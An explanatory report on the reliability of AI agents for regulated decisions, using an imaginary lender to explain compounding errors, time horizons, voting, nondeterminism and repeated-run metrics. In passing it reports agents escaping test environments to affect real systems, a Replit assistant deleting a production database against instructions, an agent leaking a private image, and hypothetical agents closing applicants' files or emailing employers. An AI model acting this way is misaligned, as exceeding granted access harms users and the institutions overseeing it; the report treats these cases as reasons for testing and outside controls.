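# Unpredictable AI agents and the reliability evidence needed before high-stakes institutions use them

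## What an AI agent is and what reliability means for one

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools to carry them out. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text piece by piece, and their tools may include a web browser, a database, an email account or a payment system. Banks, hospitals and public agencies have begun to consider agents for work that leads to decisions about people. The main doubt about these uses is reliability, because agents that do well on average still fail in ways their makers and users did not foresee. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, explains that this matters more for agents than for systems that only produce text, because an agent acts directly on the world and its errors can do harm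 before anyone can step in.

### The agent loop

The word "agent" had many competing definitions until recently. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on one: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, first assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

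Bolin points out that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it has written or edited, and that the final message merely ends the loop. The message may not match the code, so anyone who checks the agent's work has to inspect both. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a run grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The later steps of a long run may therefore be based on a summary of the earlier ones.

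An imaginary lender receives 40,000 loan applications a year and uses an agent to collect documents, check income and draft a credit decision. The agent reads an application and asks the applicant for three months of payslips. It opens the files, finds that one month is missing and asks again. It then queries a credit bureau, works out an annual income, compares the result with the lender's rules and drafts an approval or refusal with reasons. Nobody scripted that order of steps, and with another applicant the agent might query the bureau first or ask for a tax return. A run is one attempt at one application from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of actions within a run.

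A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of fields and returns one number, which the lender can later check against whether the borrower repaid. A chatbot returns one answer to one question, and a person then decides what to do with it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) distinguishes these systems from tool-using agents, which retrieve information, keep a memory of what they have done, plan sequences of actions and change things outside themselves. Checking only an agent's end product is not enough, because a lender's agent could draft the right decision after sending an applicant's payslips to the wrong address.

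### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call agents unpredictable may mean that identical runs give different results. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and usually draws one at random, and small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can add variation. These differences can grow when the model runs in a loop. A different word early on may lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result, which changes the next prompt. The lender could submit the same application twice and receive one approval and one refusal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that the steps an agent takes and the cost of a run can also vary, which makes the agent harder to audit and to budget for.

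Others mean that an agent fails on cases that look easy. Researchers call this pattern jagged competence, which *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines as strong performance with failures on particular inputs. The paper reports an example from neural networks trained on a single task. On ordinary inputs, their average error was less than one-thirtieth of the researchers' threshold. On test inputs that the researchers constructed, the same networks produced probabilities far from the correct ones, and their misreadings of categories clustered near a category boundary. The experiment did not involve lending, but it shows that a very low average error can coexist with large errors on particular inputs.

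*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses a bridge to explain why average reliability is misleading. The pylons represent what an AI system has learned, and the spans between them represent tasks on which it has to extrapolate. Suppose that half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up four fifths of the bridge, so the span at a random point on the bridge is 6.8 metres long on average. In the same way, users can encounter worse reliability than a benchmark average suggests. In this model, making the AI system larger raises the general level of reliability but does not make it more even. This mathematical result does not show that every real system will behave this way.

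An agent can also be unpredictable in the actions it chooses. It may pursue its goal in a way that its designers never considered and therefore never ruled out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a privacy breach in which an agent sent a user's private image to an outside tool. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents used open network connections to escape the test environment and affect real systems. If the lender's agent couldn't read an applicant's payslip, it might email her employer to ask about her salary. It would get the correct income figure but reveal to her employer that she wants a loan.

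These problems call for different tests. An agent with no randomness could still misread fortnightly payslips as monthly ones, and would do so every time. Running one application a hundred times shows how much the results vary, but it can reveal the payslip error only if that application includes a fortnightly payslip. Testing a wider range of applications would help find such errors. Neither test would catch the email to the employer unless the tester read the trajectory, and the lender would do better to give the agent no means of writing to employers.

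### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how dependably the agent does its intended job, without unacceptable side effects, under stated operating conditions. Those conditions are the users, inputs, tools, data and permissions that a reliability claim covers.

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose each handles 90% of the lender's applications correctly. The first fails on all self-employed applicants and only on them, while the second fails on a random tenth of applicants. Once the lender discovers the first agent's pattern, it can send self-employed applicants to its staff and use the agent for everyone else. It can't do this with the second. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about average accuracy, and add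 that it counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files as equal failures. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In their view, a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measures the difference by counting the tasks a model solves at least once (the ceiling) and the tasks it solves on every attempt (the floor). In an invented example, a model solves nine of ten tasks every time, so its floor and ceiling are both 90%. Under worse conditions, it solves each of those nine tasks on only some attempts, so the ceiling stays at 90% but the floor falls to zero. Real models show a milder version of this. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between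 floor and ceiling widened from 9 percentage points in a baseline setting to 27 in a harder one, and the ceiling also fell.

In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability still matters at present levels of accuracy. They estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. The range is a judgement with no measurement behind it, but the lender's volume shows why it is not absurd. The agent would mishandle 400 applications a year at 99% accuracy, 40 a year at 99.9%, and about two every five years at 99.999%. Whether 40 errors a year are tolerable depends on what they are, since a misspelt street name and a wrongly refused loan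 would both count.

### What a reliability claim must state

A percentage alone does not answer that question. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it specifies what counts as failure, the operating conditions under which the claim holds, and the evidence for it.

Their definition of failure covers wrong results and unacceptable conduct: policy breaches, unauthorised actions, privacy violations and unsafe use of tools. They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. This is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes down may not be the process that produced its answer. They count an agent as successful when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. This seems right for a lender, but an agent could avoid all error by handing over every case, so the lender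 also needs to record the share of cases handed over. An institution should decide in advance which failures are serious, meaning errors or unauthorised actions whose consequences it will not accept.

The evidence comes from tests before deployment and from monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while the operating conditions stay materially the same. If the lender changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects. This retesting is called requalification.

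Pan and colleagues illustrate why this matters with self-driving cars. Companies testing such cars in California report "disengagements", which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083. Waymo had more in total, 224 against Zoox's 58, because its cars drove much further. The definition of failure also limits the comparison, because a disengagement is not a crash and the count misses any dangerous moment in which nobody took over.

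For the lender, a reliability claim therefore has to specify more than "the agent is 97% accurate." A usable claim might be: "For salaried applicants who submit payslips in English, with this model, these prompts and read-only access to the credit bureau, the agent misstates annual income by more than 10% in fewer than one in 1,000 applications. We measured this on past files with verified incomes and check a fresh sample every month." Readers can see from the stated conditions that the claim does not cover self-employed applicants or emails to employers.

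### Regulated decisions and the four roles of an agent

A regulated decision is a decision about a person or firm that carries specific legal duties, such as one on credit, medical treatment or public benefits. Whether a decision is regulated depends on what it is about, whatever technology the institution uses. A lender's agent takes part in a regulated decision when it helps decide who gets a loan, but not when it drafts the lender's newsletter.

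How much an agent is allowed to do is separate from how sophisticated it is. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the OCC lists real-time credit decisions among the higher-consequence uses. It also reports the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions might pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

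Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as something developers choose. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history of such scales back to a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. For a regulated decision, a simpler division has four roles, based on what stands between the agent's output and the person the decision affects.

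| Role | What the lender's agent does | What stands between an error and the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing material | Collects documents and works out income | An underwriter, the employee who assesses loans, reads the file and decides |
| Recommending | Also drafts an approval or refusal, with reasons | An underwriter adopts, changes or rejects the draft |
| Acting after approval | Issues the decision and releases the money once an underwriter confirms | An underwriter can withhold confirmation |
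| Acting alone | Decides, informs the applicant and releases the money | Nobody checks the case beforehand |

Rabanser and colleagues accept lower reliability from tools that assist a person, because someone reviews their output. How much lower depends on how many errors the reviewer catches, and even a tool with the most modest role can cause harm. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed. An underwriter who sees only the documents that an agent collected is in a similar position.

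An agent's permissions also have to match its role. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live production database despite instructions not to. If the lender tells its agent only to recommend but leaves it a working login to the payment system, the agent can still act alone. Pan and colleagues advise institutions to enforce such limits outside the agent, where it cannot override them, and to restrict early use to tasks that a person confirms.

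The imaginary lender follows that advice and starts its agent in the recommending role. The agent can read applications, write to applicants and query the credit bureau, but it cannot issue a decision or move money. An underwriter reviews the agent's drafts and signs every approval and refusal. At 40,000 applications a year, that is about 160 drafts each working day.

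## Theory: how small errors add up over many steps

The lender's underwriters receive 160 drafts a day from the agent, which produces each one in a series of steps, such as opening a file, reading a figure or querying the credit bureau. If a draft takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, about 2% of its drafts will contain an error, or about 790 applications a year.

### Success over n steps

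If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To complete 100 steps without error 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

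In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. The number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the agent's accuracy per step and ln is the natural logarithm. For a success rate of 50%, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete about 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of short tasks, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long.

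The formula holds only if p stays the same throughout the run, errors at different steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and their own experiments show that p changes during a run.

### A constant failure rate

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, instead defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The agent may finish much faster than the person would.

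Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is the p^n formula with very short steps. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, h. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

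The horizon at any other success rate q is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives these values:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

On this account, an agent that can sometimes do two days of skilled work would be fit for tasks of a minute or two where an institution can tolerate only one failure in 1,000. Ord also calculated that the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, assuming 50% horizons kept doubling every seven months, as METR had found when he wrote. Faster doubling would shorten the delay in proportion.

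### Why the high-reliability figures are weak

Measurements exist only for the top of that table. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, a difference Ord considered within the noise. Across the models in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), however, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a constant failure rate would make it only about three times shorter. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. Its tasks were also mostly software work that a computer can score, which is quite different from reviewing loan applications.

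Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) drops the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the failure rate changes with task length. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the agent with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of 50 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord reports that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's. He concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

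The failure rate may not even fall during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. The agent passes 72% of the one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then imply that it passes only 4% of the ten-hour tasks, but it passes 25% because it still completes half of the easy ones. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that when METR's curve is shallow enough, tasks with falling, constant or rising failure rates could all have produced it.

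Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task once. If the rate rises during a task, passing the one-hour task twice is more likely. Zhao used this comparison on two public releases of METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. In the older release, the results for the five strongest models suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, that finding disappeared when Zhao separated tasks that people had timed from tasks whose times METR had estimated. Zhao's single-author preprint relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and some of its assumptions, such as that longer tasks are no harder per minute than shorter ones, cannot be verified with METR's data. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to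 settle whether the failure rate changes.

A published horizon is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would fail on the lender's ten-minute file reviews. The lender would have to measure that failure rate on its own files.

### Errors that agents repair and errors that breed errors

An agent that repairs its mistakes can have a much higher chance of success than p^n. If it gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors before they matter, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

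METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs, 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model, and saw that the later model adapted to mistakes markedly better. Agents still struggled where they received no clear feedback, which seriously limits their ability to correct errors. The lender's agent can retry a badly formatted query to the credit bureau because it gets an error message, but it gets no such message if it reads a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone even if the agent notices its mistake.

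In METR's data, human participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may correct earlier failures more often than AI agents do, but notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker participants would produce the same pattern.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The language model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15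 turns without a mistake.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The researchers judged each turn against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error did not count as a new one. To separate the effect of the text's growing length from the effect of the mistakes in it, they replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, the largest models tested were nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, and using a larger model did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because training teaches a language model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a string of wrong answers another wrong answer becomes more likely.

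Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier record helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Adding up numbers is far simpler than most agent work, though the researchers also report self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including one of online shopping. Since the reasoning models did not show the effect, an institution cannot presume its agent has the problem, but it can test for it in the same way, by planting errors in the record of a run. Agents that condense long records, as Codex does, deserve particular attention because a summary could keep a wrong income figure and omit the payslip that contradicts it.

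### Inconsistent errors in long runs

Long runs may also change the kind of error an agent makes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide error into bias, which stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. The lender's agent would have an incoherence of 0 if it always doubled an applicant's income, and 1 if it gave wrong incomes that scattered evenly around the true one.

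The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tests covered multiple-choice science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might have been due to difficulty, since harder questions take longer. To check, they also divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still more incoherent, although its accuracy was almost the same.

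This does not establish that length causes incoherence. Losing track of a problem might make a model both reason for longer and give more varied answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all but Sonnet 4, which is evidence against length itself being the cause. Incoherence is a share of error, not an error rate, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes.

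The distinction between bias and variance determines whether repetition can help. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, but bias did not change.

### A million steps without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A language model that made one error per 1,000 moves, with no correction, would almost certainly go wrong within the first 5,000. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the whole puzzle with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, by taking a vote on every move.

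The system made several separate calls to the model for each move. Each call contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote selects the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k). If each call were 99% accurate, a lead of three votes would complete the puzzle about 34% of the time, and a lead of four would complete it 99% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was closer to 99.9%, so a lead of three was enough. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the number of calls per move manageable.

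The vote has to take place at each small step. Two attempts at a long series of decisions rarely match exactly, so the computation needed to reach a winner rises exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from majority voting on the result of many steps. Working on single steps also keeps earlier mistakes out of the model's input. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same method for this puzzle and one with checkers pieces.

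The puzzle suited the method unusually well:

- The researchers knew a correct strategy and put it in every prompt.
- Each step was small enough for the right answer to be likelier than any wrong one.
- The state of the puzzle fitted into a short description, so no call needed the history.
- The system could compare answers exactly and discard the losing ones without consequences.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and they leave open which important problems would divide in this way. Parts of the lender's work might. For example, the agent could read the income on a payslip five times and compare the figures. It could not do the same with letters to applicants, because a letter can't be taken back once it is sent. Hägele and colleagues make the same objection to averaging for agents that act on the world.

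Voting also depends on errors being independent. In two trial passes over 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both. If errors were also independent in the full run, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. The number was much higher when the researchers counted very long and badly formatted answers as errors. The system discarded such answers, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

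Copies of one model can make the same mistakes. Suppose the lender has a second copy of its model check the first, and each misreads one payslip in 100. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same payslip once in 10,000. But if both misread only the fortnightly payslips, and misread all of those, the second copy would catch none of the first's errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, so an institution cannot multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

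### Groups of agents

Many systems divide work among agents that exchange messages, which creates new places for errors to enter. A taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025) lists 14 ways such systems fail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the taxonomy has a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Cohen's kappa measures how closely people agree when they sort cases into categories, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

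Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and the system only combined their outputs, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent checked the work first. These factors describe errors in the records of the agents' work, so they do not mean that groups gave 17 times as many wrong final answers. The paper's summary reports only that errors tend to spread further without central checking.

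The effect on results depended on the task. A centrally coordinated group did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial reasoning, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task where each step constrained the next, every kind of group did worse, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coordination, which requires agents to compress what they know into messages and, under a fixed budget, leaves them less capacity for the task. Groups also tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, so adding agents is unlikely to help a lender whose agent already handles most applications correctly.

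Agents that can see each other's answers may also stop correcting them. A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive justifications, which the others defer to. This could not happen in Meyerson and colleagues' system, because each call produced its vote without access to the other votes.

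Long chains of delegation create a further risk. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with hierarchies of agents in which breaches of authorisation became more common as the chain grew, even where the agents completed more of their tasks.

### Failures that are not slips

Every calculation so far treats failure as a step that goes wrong. An agent can also get every step right and still produce an outcome its designers would have forbidden had they thought of it. Suppose the lender tells its agent to reduce the number of incomplete applications and lets it close files. The agent could close the files of everyone who has been slow to send a payslip. Each tool call would succeed, and the number of incomplete applications would fall. Raising p does not prevent this and may make it worse, since a more accurate agent is better at carrying out whatever plan it chooses.

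Averaging also cannot remove such a failure if the agent chooses the same route every time. Hägele and colleagues used tests with clear right answers, and they warn that if developers specify a training objective badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink.

Pan and colleagues sort the failures of AI systems into four levels, which separate slips from misconduct and indicate where a remedy belongs. Applied to the lender, they look like this:

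| Level | Mechanism | Lender's example | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | A single step goes wrong | The model reads a fortnightly payslip as monthly | Check the figure against a second source |
| Operating loop | The agent misses an error, or builds on one in its record | A wrong income stays in the record and shapes later steps | Validate results between steps, and allow the agent to go back |
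| Conduct | The agent exceeds its authority, even if each step works | It closes the files of slow applicants | Remove the permission, or block the action from outside the agent |
| Network and governance | Agents fail together, lose information in messages or pass on authority that nobody checks | A second copy of the model approves the first copy's mistake | Use an independent check, and preserve disagreements |

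One incident can involve all four levels. In the cybersecurity escapes that Pan and colleagues cite, finding the open connection was a component failure, and continuing outside the test environment was a failure of the operating loop. The unauthorised effects on real systems were a failure of conduct, and the weak oversight of the test was a failure of governance. A more accurate model would not have closed the connection. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's and restricting its access as they would an untrusted computer account's.

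## Controlled experiments: the same task run many times

Researchers cannot find an agent's actual failure rate by calculation alone, so they run the agent several times on each task, sometimes with small changes to the wording or the tools, and compare the results.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each next piece of text, or token. When users set it to zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

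A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 experiment in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

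The difference comes from rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The lender's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. The effect is tiny, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

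Engineers often attribute differences between runs to the many processors on a graphics chip, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because the calculations that produce an answer do not depend on which processor finishes first. Rabanser and colleagues still list the scheduling of these calculations as a possible source of the differences, alongside rounding and server load.

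When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a test on a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. A lender that runs its own model could accept the delay to make its agent's decisions easier to reconstruct, but one that rents a model over the internet can do so only if the provider offers the option. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, the agent may act differently if an applicant words a letter differently or the credit bureau is slow to respond.

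### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^k is more useful to a lender that acts on every run.

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. To estimate pass^k, imagine picking k of those n runs at random and ask how likely it is that all of them were successes:

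pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Researchers then average the results over all tasks.

If four of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in the measured success rate inflates its square. The formula also requires at least k runs, so an experiment with five runs per task cannot estimate pass^8.

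Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can have very different values of pass^8:

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic: solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |

pass^8 is not an error rate. The lender handles each application once, so either agent would mishandle 8,000 of its 40,000 applications a year. The difference lies in what the lender can do about them. It could run the erratic agent twice on each application and send any disagreement to an underwriter. If each run gives either the right decision or the wrong one, the runs would disagree on 32% of applications and agree on the wrong decision on only 4%. The same check would catch none of the steady agent's errors, since its runs always agree. On the other hand, the steady agent treats identical applications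 alike, while the erratic agent could approve one and refuse the other.

### An experiment on 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues repeatedly tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One of these, GAIA, contains 165 questions for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, read files and run code to find a short factual answer. People answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly.

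The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in exactly the expected state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then varied the conditions and collected further information:

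- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction with the same meaning, imitating real users with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.
- **Tool faults.** Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Altered interfaces.** The tools returned the same information under different field names and in different formats, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".
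- **Confidence.** After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer's payment.

### The four dimensions and their formulas

The researchers calculated 12 measures and grouped them under their four dimensions of reliability. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

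| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up under changed conditions | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is informative | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
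| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

The consistency formula gives the steady agent a score of 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the formula measures agreement between runs. Using five runs per task makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2.

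The full consistency score also covers costs and trajectories, meaning which actions the agent takes and in what order. Suppose the lender's agent reads a payslip, queries the credit bureau and drafts a decision, and on the next run queries the bureau before reading the payslip. It gets full marks for the mix of actions, which is identical, but one third for their order, because two of the three positions differ. Costs score lower the more they vary from run to run.

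Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. To measure it, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates successes from failures. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so an agent that assigns confidence at random scores about 0.5.

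An agent can be well calibrated but bad at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. If the lender's agent is right on 80% of applications and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but an underwriter cannot tell which drafts need checking. If it reports 60% for every correct draft and 50% for every wrong one, its calibration is poor, but the underwriter can find every error by checking the drafts marked 50%. The predictability formula, which statisticians call the Brier score, rewards both abilities.

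The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare, and an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet.

Their safety score has the same weakness, though. It gives violations a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation on 4%. A lender would need to see the number of serious failures as well as the score.

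### What the experiment found

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Princeton University's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results, with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

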